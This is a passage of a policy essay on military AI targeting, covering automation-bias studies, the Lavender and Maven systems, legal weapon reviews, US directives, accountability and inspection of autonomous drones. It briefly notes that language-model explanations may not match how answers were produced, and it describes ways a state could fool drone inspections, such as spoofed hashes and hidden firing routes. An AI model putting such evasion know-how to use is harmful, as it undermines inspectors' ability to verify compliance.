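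In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age from the earlier survey who had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to check the advice, members of the public switched to a wrong AI answer in 9.0% of rounds with AI advice, and cadets in 3.9%. The AI was right in about half of these rounds, so the rates roughly double when only rounds with wrong advice are counted. A statistical model that adjusts for age, sex, practice scores and views of AI estimates these higher rates at 18.2% for the public and 8.3% for cadets.

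This supports the view that military users can resist a machine that is wrong, though it doesn't establish why. The cadets had studied AI, had military training, and were much better at the task. In untimed practice rounds they identified 77% of the aircraft correctly, while the public identified 52%, about the same as guessing. People who are guessing have little reason to prefer their own answer to the machine's. Practice scores showed no effect in the model, but five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill.

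Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when they read that the adviser had undergone extensive testing and training, and in 4.6% when they read that these were still under way. The description had nothing to do with the adviser's accuracy in the experiment, so the cadets' extra trust was misplaced. Kahn and colleagues see the difference as a sign of well-calibrated trust, and trusting a tested adviser more would be sensible in a real unit. But soldiers would probably respond the same way if a manufacturer exaggerated its test results.

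Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, and conclude that people distrust the machine more often than they overtrust it. That figure is hard to accept because, if the advice was correct in only about half of the rounds, people would have rejected nine out of ten correct recommendations. The count probably includes participants who had already given the right answer and so had nothing to change.

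People do sometimes overrule a machine that is right. In 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification.

The experiment probably also made it unusually easy to stay suspicious, because half of the advice was wrong. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more automation bias errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. Reviewers may therefore catch a smaller share of errors as the software improves. For example, if 10 in 100 recommendations are wrong and reviewers catch 80% of the errors, they approve two wrong targets per 100 recommendations. If engineers reduce the errors to 2 in 100 and the reviewers, now used to a reliable system, catch only 30%, they approve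 1.4 on average. Wrong approvals fall by less than a third even though the software makes a fifth as many errors.

The cadets took a median of 12 minutes to complete the survey, and no lives depended on their answers. A targeting officer near the end of a night shift may do much worse, or may take more care because people will die if she is wrong.

### Lavender and the Gospel

The most serious allegations of approval without checking concern Israel's war in Gaza. +972 Magazine's *'Lavender'* (2024), by the journalist Yuval Abraham, uses accounts from Israeli intelligence sources to describe a system that marks people as suspected militants. They said that Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians, that the army used it knowing about 10% of its identifications were wrong, and that early in the war officers could adopt its lists without examining the underlying intelligence. In the extract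 in Longreads' *Lavender* (2024), one source said that people often served only as a "rubber stamp", and that he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to make sure it was a man.

In 2023, +972 reported on Habsora, or the Gospel, a system that identifies buildings to bomb. The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza* quotes the report's statement that Habsora generates targets "almost automatically". A former intelligence officer called the system "a mass assassination factory".

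In a statement quoted in IBTimes UK's *Israeli AI Technology Used to Identify 37,000 Hamas Targets*, the Israeli military denied using any AI system "that identifies terrorist operatives". It described its systems as information management tools that help analysts. According to an interview with Abraham reposted by the AI Incident Database, the military said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) reports that the military also rejected "outright" the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people. But in November 2023 it had acknowledged using automatic tools "to produce targets at a fast pace".

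Kahn and colleagues, citing a Washington Post investigation from December 2024, think the early accounts of decisions within seconds were probably wrong. In their view, the army's use of Lavender reflected how much certainty its commanders required before a strike. That would put more of the responsibility on whoever set the required level, but approvals could still have been quick, since a commander can accept a high error rate and also let his staff hurry. It is fairly well established that Israel used software to produce targets quickly, but the error rate and the length of the checks remain in dispute. Approval logs that recorded times and refusals would resolve much of this dispute.

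If the reported figures are right, the checks were far too limited for the task. One person spending 20 seconds on each of 37,000 names would finish in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. A 10% error rate would make about 3,700 of those names wrong. Checking that the target is a man catches the error when the system has marked a woman or a girl, but misses every man it has wrongly marked. At an hour per name, 100 analysts working eight hours a day would have needed 46 days. More careful checking was possible, but it would have required more analysts or a slower campaign.

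### Maven and language models

The American system Maven began as a tool for labelling drone video, and targeting staff can now use it from detection to strike. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes the process. Maven combines many sources of data, 179 of them at the US command for the Middle East in 2024. Image recognition software draws a yellow box around a possible target. In the same program, a user can select the target, compare available weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, order the attack and watch the result.

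The United States has confirmed that it used Maven in the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026. Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) cites senior officials who said the Pentagon relied on it to identify priority targets and help choose weapons. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. They had struck more than 13,000 by 9 April, according to military figures reported in Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare*. In the first days, the United States and Israel hit far more targets per day than in any of their other recent campaigns, according to Airwars' *Record pace of strikes in Iran bombing campaign* (2026).

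Maven also includes language models, which answer analysts' questions in ordinary language, work with documents that users upload, look for patterns in thousands of detections and help develop possible courses of action. An anonymous American official told the journalist Katrina Manson that language models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition. The model in Maven has been Anthropic's Claude. Claims that it was used in the Iran war rest on press reports, and RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* presents them that way. One of these reports, summarised in OODA Loop's *Anthropic's AI tool Claude central to U.S. campaign in Iran*, says the system helped provide real-time targeting, but that doesn't establish what Claude contributed to any particular strike. CSIS also notes reports that American forces used Claude, through an unspecified system made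 by Maven's main contractor Palantir, in the capture of the former Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro.

Anthropic's terms barred the use of Claude in fully autonomous lethal weapons. The company refused to drop this restriction when the Pentagon demanded a contract for "any lawful use", and the Pentagon then declared the company a supply chain risk. The restriction does not affect how carefully people check Maven's recommendations.

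Language models make independent checking harder in a way that image recognition does not. An analyst can see when image recognition software has mistakenly put a yellow box around a tree. But if a language model summarises forty intelligence reports and leaves out the one that mentions children at the site, the summary looks complete. To notice the omission, she would have to read the reports, which is the work the software is supposed to save her. If she asks the model to explain its answer, the explanation may not match how the model produced it.

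CSIS writes that Maven can speed up decisions without loss of rigour. The gain in speed is well documented, but evidence on rigour must include error rates. Al-Monitor (2026) reports that the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance in the war. On the first day of the war, bombs hit a primary school in the Iranian city of Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them students. Klare cites a New York Times report that an ongoing investigation had found the United States responsible. That finding does not establish whether software proposed the school as a target, or what the people who approved the strike saw.

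### The arithmetic of attention

The time available to review each target is the reviewers' total working hours divided by the number of recommendations. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000. Twenty reviewers working 12 hours a day have a total of 240 hours to divide among that day's recommendations.

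| Recommendations per day | Time for each |
|---|---|
| 400 | 36 minutes |
| 1,000 | 14 minutes |
| 10,000 | 86 seconds |
| 43,200 | 20 seconds |

The first row is close to the Iran campaign's later pace of 300 to 500 targets a day, reached after three weeks, and the second matches its opening day. So the public figures alone do not imply that people approved strikes within seconds. The staffs in that war presumably had more than 20 people, and they may have prepared many of the first day's targets long before. But the figures count only targets struck. If reviewers considered ten candidates for each strike on the opening day, their workload would match the third row, and they also had other work to do.

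Since 2003, the time available for thought has fallen proportionally less than the number of staff. Two thousand people working 12 hours on 1,000 targets would have 24 hours of labour for each target. But Drew Cukor, Maven's founding director, recalls that analysts used to spend 97% of their time gathering data. That leaves about 43 minutes of analysis per target, compared with 14 minutes for the smaller staff if the software does all the gathering. The comparison is very rough because many of the 2,000 were probably not analysts.

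Small error rates matter at this scale. An error rate of 5%, chosen only for illustration, would make 650 of 13,000 recommendations wrong. Reviewers who caught 80% of these would approve 130 wrong strikes. To approve fewer than ten over the whole campaign, they would have to catch more than 98%.

Longer checks don't always catch more errors. A trained operator can see in a second that the algorithm has marked a tree as a target. But if a building was a barracks last year and is a clinic now, she could study the satellite picture for 14 minutes and still approve the strike. To find that error, she needs a more recent source or a phone call to someone who knows the town.

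### Ways to make approval a better check

The case for human approval is strongest when a competent operator has evidence beyond the software's output. For example, an operator who sees on video that a man the software flagged as armed has no weapon can reject the flag. Most proposed remedies try to make such corrections more common.

Training helps, but mostly with errors that crews have rehearsed. After 2003, the US Army accepted that Patriot is sometimes wrong, taught operators to question its classifications and had them practise incidents like the two shootdowns. But Hawley reports that the Army did not substantially lengthen the training, and that soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became proficient. In tests of new software, similar incidents still occurred, especially when events departed from the script. He recommends difficult cases that teach crews when to doubt the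 system, instead of drills that teach them to follow procedures.

A forced delay would keep the approval button locked for a set time. It would probably have saved the Tornado, since the British inquiry found that the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft if the crew had waited to fire. A crew facing a real missile might not survive the wait, though, so a delay suits planned strikes better than self-defence. A delay also gives the reviewer no new information, and she may just wait for the button to unlock instead of reviewing the strike.

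It may be better to have the reviewer identify the object before she sees the software's answer. The participants in the aircraft experiments did this, and some still switched to the wrong answer, but they had at least formed a view they could defend. This takes more of the reviewer's time, so a unit could do it for only a random sample of recommendations.

Second sources and second reviewers help to the extent that they are independent. If two sources rely on the same phone's location, the second adds almost nothing. Two reviewers who each catch 80% of errors would together catch 96% if their misses were unrelated, but if they look at the same screen they will tend to miss the same errors. An outside authority can provide a more independent check. After the F/A-18 shootdown, the US Air Force took over the decision on every Patriot launch, even in self-defence. No further Patriot launches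 followed in that war, but Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for such a procedure, so the rule in effect took Patriot out of use.

A unit can measure its reviewers' vigilance directly by inserting false targets into the recommendations and counting how many they reject. Airports test baggage screeners similarly, by adding images of weapons to X-ray pictures. If a unit handles 400 recommendations a day, making eight of them (2%) false would produce 60 tests in about eight days. If reviewers rejected all 60, the upper bound on their miss rate would be 5% under the 3/*n* rule. Reviewers who know that some targets are false may also stay more alert.

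The false targets must resemble the software's real errors, because a reviewer who rejects every picture of a tree might still approve a strike on a clinic. The unit also needs a reliable way to prevent anyone from attacking a false target by accident. It should test this safeguard before relying on it, given the confusion over "ready" launchers in 2003.

Testing reviewers does little good if the organisation discourages them from rejecting strikes. Kahn and colleagues point out that if official procedures call for soldiers to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with senior officers, not the operator's psychology. A commander who learns that his reviewers catch only 30% of false targets can add staff or slow the campaign. If he does neither, and 10% of the software's recommendations are wrong, about 7% of the approved strikes will be wrong.

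## What must a state check before it fields an autonomous weapon?

The main international rule on whether a state's forces may use an autonomous weapon is Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. It requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances".

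### The duty to review new weapons

More than 170 states have joined the protocol, including China, Russia and the United Kingdom. The United States, Israel, Türkiye, India, Pakistan and Iran have not, so the article does not bind the countries that make the Harpy and the Kargu-2. The United States has nevertheless reviewed its weapons under its own rules since 1974. The ICRC argues that every state should review its weapons, because a state cannot meet its other obligations without knowing whether its weapons are lawful.

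Government lawyers usually start by asking whether a treaty bans the weapon outright, as one bans blinding lasers. They also ask whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether soldiers can direct it at a military target at all. They assess the weapon's expected use, not every conceivable misuse, because soldiers can misuse any weapon.

The protocol lets each state decide how to review weapons. In Britain, military lawyers at the defence ministry's doctrine centre carry out the reviews, while Sweden has a committee that includes medical and technical experts. A state that buys a finished weapon must also review it, although it may depend on the seller for the data.

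Researchers have found evidence of a regular review procedure in only about twenty states. Others may review weapons quietly or rely on the seller's assurances. The protocol does not oblige states to publish their findings, and they seldom do. A frank review lists the conditions in which a weapon fails, which would be useful to an enemy. It is also legal advice, which governments tend to keep confidential. A published restriction could become evidence against the state after a strike that goes wrong. States dropped the provisions on legal review from the CCW expert group's 2026 text.

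### Reviewing a weapon with a learned model

The munition with the launcher classifier takes more work to review than an artillery shell. A lawyer reviewing a shell can get much of what she needs from a data sheet, such as how far the fragments fly and how often the fuse fails.

She has to establish exactly what she is reviewing: the version of the network, the threshold, the sensors, and any other equipment that sends data to the munition. Suppose she approves "the munition" with a threshold of 0.92 but doesn't write the number into the approval. Someone can later lower it to 0.90, and the munition will attack the logging truck with her apparent consent.

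The setting of use has to be equally definite. The reviewer needs to know the terrain, the season, the hours of use, the civilian vehicles likely to be present, and how long the munition will search, so "against enemy missile launchers" is too vague.

Then she can ask for test data that fit the setting, broken down by type of object. If the munition flew 300 passes without a wrongful match but only 12 of them involved logging trucks, the true error rate for logging trucks could still be as high as 22%. She also needs a list of untested conditions.

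Humanitarian law sets no permitted error rate, so a reviewer cannot just compare the test result with a limit. She has to ask whether a commander who knew the result could still direct the weapon at military objectives and judge the expected harm to civilians. A classifier that mistakes one logging truck in 50 for a target may cause no wrongful strikes over empty desert. Beside a sawmill with 40 trucks a day, it would produce about four false matches every five days. The same test report can therefore support approving the weapon for use in the desert and refusing it near the sawmill. Soldiers need limits on where they can use the weapon in terms they can apply, such as "not within five kilometres of a road open to civilian lorries".

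The approval also needs a rule for updates, because developers may replace the software every few weeks. A workable one might look like this:

| Change | What it requires |
|---|---|
| New map display, separate from the targeting software | Ordinary software tests |
| Recogniser retrained for the same targets and setting | Tests on secret images and some new flights; a lawyer examines any type of object on which errors rose |
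| Lower threshold or new sensor | New test data and a new legal review |
| New kind of target, region or season | New test data and a new legal review |
| Learning during use | No approval, unless engineers can show in advance what the system may learn |

Testers should compare every retrained version with the one the lawyers reviewed, not just with its predecessor, because small increases in the error rate can compound. Suppose the army accepts a new version if its error rate is at most 10% higher than the previous version's. If a version lasts five weeks, there will be ten updates in about a year. All ten could pass while the error rate grows from one in 200 to one in 77. Somebody other than the developer should also decide which row of the table a change belongs in, since developers will be in a hurry to get their software to the front.

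### Directive 3000.09

The United States has published the most detailed policy, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. The department first issued it in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) is the revised version. Since September 2025 the department has also called itself the Department of War.

The directive requires a weapon's design to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not define "appropriate". Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* cites a 2016 statement in which American diplomats explained that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on the setting. That is reasonable, but the phrase alone gives an official little basis for refusing a weapon.

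The 2023 directive explains how to get approval for an autonomous weapon. It neither bans these weapons nor requires a human in the loop. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* made the same two points about the policy before the 2023 revision. Even so, people often misread the directive as a ban. In June 2026, a Pentagon official said in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities.

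The Department of Defense requires three senior officials to approve such a weapon before formal development: the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Three officials must approve it again before fielding, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research and engineering. By then, the legal review must be complete, and the weapon must have been tested under realistic conditions, including possible enemy action. The developers must have shown that trained operators can understand the controls, and there must be a plan to monitor changes in the data and surroundings. The weapon must also be designed to keep attacks within the intended area and time, and to break off or request operator input if it can't.

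The technology and data must also be "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel". The directive doesn't define "explainable", so a developer might believe that providing a heat map is enough to comply.

Many weapons do not need the senior review. Applied to some familiar cases, the rules work as follows.

| Weapon | Senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised gun that shoots down missiles aimed at a crewed ship | No | Exception for defending people against sudden or massed attacks |
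| Supervised gun that protects an uncrewed boat from other vessels | No | Exception for defending uncrewed vehicles and vessels |
| Drone that marks vehicles, with an operator choosing each target | No | Semi-autonomous |
| Drone that bombs whatever matches its profile on a road | Yes | It chooses its targets and is not defending a ship, base or vehicle |
| Automatic gun that fires at people near a base | Yes | The defensive exceptions cover only objects |
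| Sea mine | No | The directive does not cover mines |

The exception for semi-autonomous weapons depends on how the armed forces intend to use them. Just Security reports that Anduril's Altius drone can carry out a whole mission by itself, but in practice an operator makes the final decision to attack. If the drone had no mode intended for autonomous attack, it could avoid the senior review. In September 2026, the chair gave the CCW expert group a reading that classifies weapons by their capability, regardless of their purpose. Under that reading, the drone could be an autonomous weapon even if the United States classified it as semi-autonomous.

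An operator may also choose a "specific target group" instead of individual targets. Just Security describes a brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a formation of tanks seen 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The directive doesn't specify whether the drones may then search the area for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, and the answer determines whether the swarm needed the senior review.

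A modified weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those approved, so that it falls outside the approval. An approval for "armoured vehicles in Europe" would cover many more retrained versions than one for a single type of launcher in summer. Smaller changes still require tests to confirm that critical safety features have not got worse. The Department of Defense also wants evidence that engineers can reprogram the system quickly, which helps them correct faults but makes frequent new versions more likely.

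The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. Human Rights Watch (2023) wants the Pentagon to limit these waivers and make its reviews transparent. It also objects that the directive does not apply to the CIA, which has been active in using armed drones.

### New orders and fewer testers

The directive may soon change. In June 2026 President Trump ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The deadline passed in early September, and the 2023 version still appears to be the latest published. The memorandum calls for faster adoption of AI and for systems that are reliable, robust and controllable, so an update could shorten the weapon reviews or make their requirements more exact.

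Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, fears that the Pentagon will move too fast. Gallego (2026) asked the Pentagon whether the group developing its autonomous weapons has dedicated staff to analyse harm to civilians. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 revision, told NOTUS that he was less concerned because he expects the military to want reliable weapons. Armies have a strong interest in reliable weapons, but that interest protects their own soldiers and missions better than it protects civilians.

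The directive also relies heavily on the Pentagon's operational test office, which Congress created in 1983 to judge weapons independently of the people who develop and buy them. The office sets standards for realistic tests of autonomous weapons, approves test plans for the largest programmes, and decides what data units must collect after fielding. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it cut to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior executive, about half its previous staff, because he considered much of its work redundant. The armed services have their own testers, but those testers belong to the organisations that want the weapons.

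NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey by GAO, the congressional audit office. GAO questioned officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including tools that identify targets. Four said that their project's requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. These principles are guidance, some projects were at an early stage, and ten is a small sample. Still, officials should be able to answer that question for any project that will need a monitoring plan before fielding. The office that helps teams apply the principles had filled three of its ten posts.

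### British, NATO and Chinese wording

Britain's main policy is Joint Service Publication 936, which covers military AI in general. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional journal, quotes the publication's standard as "appropriate human oversight", whereas other British doctrine refers to "meaningful human control" through human involvement suited to the context. NATO's principles call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility. All of these phrases leave the amount of human involvement to whoever applies them. A British or American reviewer could approve the road drone for half an hour on a closed road and refuse it for four hours in ordinary traffic.

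China's 2022 working paper for the CCW expert group instead describes an "unacceptable" autonomous weapon by five features: it is lethal, acts without human control throughout its task, cannot be stopped once started, kills indiscriminately, and learns by itself in ways that exceed human expectations. A weapon must apparently have all five, so the road drone would not fit the description if it had an abort command. The list is more concrete than "appropriate", but it would exclude almost nothing an army would want to buy, since few commanders would want a weapon they could never switch off. The paper also says little about how a state should test acceptable weapons.

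### When the supplier sets the limit

The software's supplier may also have a view on which uses it is fit for. Anthropic refuses to let the Pentagon use Claude in fully autonomous weapons, partly because it doubts the model's reliability. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, the company holds that Claude "is not ready for safe use" in such weapons or in the mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon answers that it, not a private company, must decide which functions are safe for its AI tools.

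The developer and the military each have part of the knowledge a reviewer needs. The developer knows how it trained the model and where the model tends to fail. The military knows the weapon, the enemy and the setting, and may be unable to share those details. A model that is unfit to choose targets in a city might be adequate for a narrow task at sea, and a general ban in a contract doesn't distinguish between the two. But a military that overrides the developer's warning should have test results that justify doing so.

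The litigation has not settled who is right about the model, because a judge can decide whether the government treated a supplier lawfully without deciding whether a language model can tell a troop carrier from a bus. On 26 March 2026 Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the supply chain designation and the government's other measures against Anthropic. She found that the measures appeared designed to punish the company. Michigan Public's *Judge temporarily blocks Trump administration's Anthropic ban* (2026) quotes her as writing that if the Pentagon was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude". Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported another ruling for Anthropic in August.

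The White House memorandum goes further than the Pentagon's position in the contract dispute. Agencies must ensure, by contract or other means, that no company can disable an AI system that American forces depend on, or prevent its use. As far as the law permits, they must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, though they can grant exceptions of up to a year. The concern is legitimate, because a supplier that could switch off a weapon during a battle would endanger the soldiers using it. The memorandum also forbids suppliers to make material changes to a system without the government's knowledge and approval, which helps reviewers keep track of which version they approved.

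A supplier can still decline to sell. But once it has sold a model on these terms, it can no longer limit how the military uses the model, so the government's own reviewers have to catch any problems the supplier was worried about.

### Who answers for an unforeseen error?

Suppose the weapon passes its review and then kills the driver of a logging truck. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that there may be nobody we can fairly blame. Writers call this the responsibility gap.

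Sparrow starts from the premise that a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered, for reasons of its own. The programmers may have warned that the machine could behave unpredictably, and a system that learns from experience will do things they did not intend. The commander did not choose the target and could not have predicted it. Punishing the machine makes no sense, because it cannot suffer. Sparrow concludes that using such weapons would be wrong.

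Sparrow's argument is strongest for machines that form their own reasons. The classifier in the munition is much simpler. People chose its training pictures, set its threshold and launched the munition into the valley, and each of these decisions can be careless. Sparrow accepts that people remain responsible for less autonomous weapons.

The best basis for holding a commander responsible is his own decision to launch the weapon, and the state's review of the weapon largely determines what he could have known at the time. Lawyers often cite command responsibility instead. Under this doctrine, a court can convict a commander who knew, or should have known, that his subordinates were committing crimes and did not prevent or punish them. The doctrine fits autonomous weapons badly because software is not a subordinate and cannot commit a crime.

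If the approval covered only open desert and he launched the munition beside the sawmill, he ignored a known limit. That looks reckless, although international courts have differed on whether recklessness is enough for a war crime. If the developers had seen the classifier confuse logging trucks with launchers and left this out of the test report, they bear most of the blame. If officials read about the confusion and approved the munition for the valley anyway, most of the blame falls on the officials.

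American law makes the developers hard to sue. Since a Supreme Court decision in 1988, a contractor can escape liability for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the contractor disclosed the dangers it knew about. It is unclear how this would apply to a recogniser, since nobody can write a precise specification of a launcher. A court might decide that the government never approved one, or it might accept the labelled pictures as the specification.

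A gap in responsibility remains if everyone was careful. Suppose the tests included logging trucks in snow, the results were good, and the classifier failed only because of an unusual load in low sun. Armies already have accidents of this sort. If a well-maintained bomb loses a fin and lands on a farm, usually nobody goes to prison, and few people conclude that such bombs are immoral. The more serious danger may be that a dozen people each made a small mistake and can point to someone else's approval. The American requirement that three named officials sign twice helps, provided that somebody keeps the evidence they saw.

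A state can be responsible for a violation even if no individual is guilty. Under Additional Protocol I, it answers for all acts of its armed forces and must pay compensation for violations where the case demands it. It cannot blame its software, because its forces chose to use it. But it owes compensation only for a violation, and an honest and reasonable mistake about a target may not be one. In 1996 the United States agreed, without accepting legal liability, to pay $61.8 million to the families of those killed when the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. A state can compensate the truck driver's family in the same way, but the family has little power to make it pay. Compensation also doesn't answer Sparrow's moral objection that nobody in particular is to blame.

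### What other people can learn from a state's own review

The government that reviews a weapon has usually also paid for it and wants to use it. Its lawyers, even if honest, may see only the test data that the programme gives them. If the government publishes its review policy but not the results, outsiders can learn that a procedure exists and which officials can reject a weapon, but not whether those officials have ever done so.

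Breaking Defense reports that the Pentagon said in 2019, seven years after the first version of Directive 3000.09, that no weapon had yet needed the senior review. The prospect of the review may have discouraged developers from proposing risky weapons, or the exceptions may have been so broad that every project fitted into one. To know which explanation is right, outsiders would need to know which projects had used an exception, and why. The Department of Defense requires written records of those decisions but does not require their publication.

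Auditors and legislators can see more. A law passed in December 2024 requires the Pentagon to report annually to congressional committees on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The Senate's 2026 draft of the annual defence bill would also require reports on incidents and details of safety tests, according to NOTUS. The House draft was less detailed, and in July the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* described the prospects of the Senate's provisions as uncertain. Such reports could reassure Americans without revealing the weapons' weaknesses to the enemy, but they would do much less for people in the countries where the weapons are used.

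A government could publish some facts without much harm to its military: how many weapons it reviewed, how many it refused or restricted, how often it waived the procedure, and whether the reviewers had their own test data. A record of refusals would be fairly good evidence that the reviewers had real power. But a foreign government still could not use that record to check that the software in a particular drone is the version that passed.

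## Can inspectors tell an autonomous weapon from a remotely controlled one?

If two rival states agreed to keep their remotely controlled drones and give up autonomous ones, inspectors from one state might find 10,000 drones in the other's depot, each with a camera, a computer, a radio and a warhead. Autonomous drones could have exactly the same parts. Kallenborn points out in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* (2025) that autonomy may be "just a setting" on a drone that an operator otherwise controls.

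Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, expects armed forces to refuse to let inspectors read a weapon's software because they would find it too intrusive. Even if they allowed it, they could quickly load a modified program afterwards, so he considers it "virtually impossible" to confirm in advance that an uncrewed weapon cannot attack by itself. Altmann, a physicist, wants a ban on autonomous weapons, so he has little reason to exaggerate the problem.

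The US National Security Commission on AI, which advised the president and Congress until 2021, called arms control of AI-enabled weapons "currently technically unverifiable". According to The Cipher Brief, the commission also thought that legally binding limits would probably require effective verification, and it urged the United States to develop ways to verify compliance.

Inspectors have told identical-looking weapons apart before. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) describe the two missiles as externally identical, but their warhead configurations differed, so inspectors could distinguish them by measuring neutrons. Nobody has a comparable measurement for a drone's software. Fujimoto and Benz want AI researchers to help develop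 verification tools, and suggest that states could meanwhile build confidence by sharing information about their military AI.

### Detecting a violation in time

Verification doesn't have to catch every violation. Mittelsteadt (2021), in *AI Verification*, quotes a test from Paul Nitze, an American arms negotiator and former deputy secretary of defense. If the other side breaks the limits "in any militarily significant way", a state should find out in time to respond and deny the other side the benefit. By this test, missing a dozen illegal drones would hardly matter, but missing several hundred might.

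If inspectors could recognise the software, and 500 of the 10,000 drones were autonomous on the day of the inspection, checking 60 at random would give them a 95% chance of finding at least one. Detecting a later conversion in time would be harder. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (Lamberth and Scharre, 2023) observes that updating software is far quicker than building another missile. Inspectors might find nothing wrong in March, and the government could convert all 10,000 drones in one night in April.

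The other state could convert its own drones just as quickly. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers fitting military drones with devices that verify what their AI chips do. A state could stop the verification at any moment, but the paper suggests that this might still be stable if both sides wanted it and could respond in kind. It would be weak arms control, because a state can respond overnight only if it has already written and tested the autonomous software. Both sides would therefore keep the software for the banned weapon ready to load.

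### Opening part of the drone

Mittelsteadt's main proposal is to show inspectors only the parts of a drone they need to see. The owner divides the drone's systems into closed "quarantine zones" and open "verification zones". Inspectors assume AI may be running anywhere in the closed zones. The system that releases the weapon must be in an open zone, where inspectors trace every route by which a command to fire could arrive. If any route starts in a closed zone, they cannot certify the drone.

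A short program called a checkpoint can control what passes between the zones. It might accept target coordinates from navigation software but reject a command to fire from the same source. On the drone with twelve bombs, the checkpoint could be part of the release interlock, which would also require an operator's command for each bomb. Inspectors could read all of the checkpoint's code, while the army could retrain its recogniser every week without showing the recogniser to anyone. This is the most promising of the inspection proposals because a government would have to reveal very little.

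A government could defeat it by hiding a second route to the bomb rack, so inspectors would have to check the wiring as well as the program. Mittelsteadt also acknowledges that many existing weapons are too interconnected to divide this way. States would have to redesign them over many years, and openness about the design could help hackers.

Loitering munitions are even harder to inspect because they have no bomb rack and attack by steering themselves or being steered into a target, such as a vehicle. A checkpoint could control whether the warhead arms, but an operator might arm it at launch and leave the rest to the software.

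The checkpoint also shows only that a command came from outside the drone, and a program in the control station could have sent it. Inspectors would therefore need to examine the station too, and then every computer that can send it instructions. They might never finish in the networked forces Sari describes, where the parts of a weapon change from one engagement to the next.

A less intrusive inspection would look only for specialised AI chips. Kallenborn would also look for them in wreckage. He thinks finding one proves little, because a remotely controlled drone can use it to process images or to steer at the end of its flight, but that finding none is strong evidence against autonomy. Mittelsteadt is more cautious, since an ordinary processor may be enough for a small drone. His caution seems right, because the Harpy, for instance, doesn't need AI to recognise a radar. The absence of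 a chip is the strongest evidence in a large, fast drone that would have to recognise targets in camera images.

### Checking for changes after the visit

To detect later changes to the software, inspectors could keep its hash, a short code computed from the whole program. Mittelsteadt gives the example of the Book of Genesis, which a common hash function turns into 64 characters. Changing a single letter would produce a completely different code, and nobody can reconstruct the text from the code. If inspectors compute the hash again a year later and it matches, they know the program is the same, even though they never kept a copy.

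A good hash function makes it practically impossible to forge a match, but a dishonest owner has easier ways to cheat. If the drone's own computer calculates the hash, the owner can store the old program and calculate the hash from that while running a new program. To prevent this, the inspectors would need their own device inside the weapon, and the owner might suspect that it was being used for spying.

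Harmless software updates would also cause mismatches, because adding a map symbol changes the hash as completely as adding a new way of attacking. An army that updates its software every few weeks would produce a mismatch each time. It would be better to hash only the checkpoint, which rarely needs to change.

Mittelsteadt discusses two other methods. In the first, engineers scramble the program so that it still runs but nobody can understand it, and inspectors compare the scrambled copies. But in 2021, unscrambling a program protected by the best available techniques took only about a day. The second method uses the faint electromagnetic radiation that electronics emit when they run a program. A sensor on the drone would record the normal pattern and report deviations. In Pentagon-funded research, a similar method detected malicious software more than 99% of the time.

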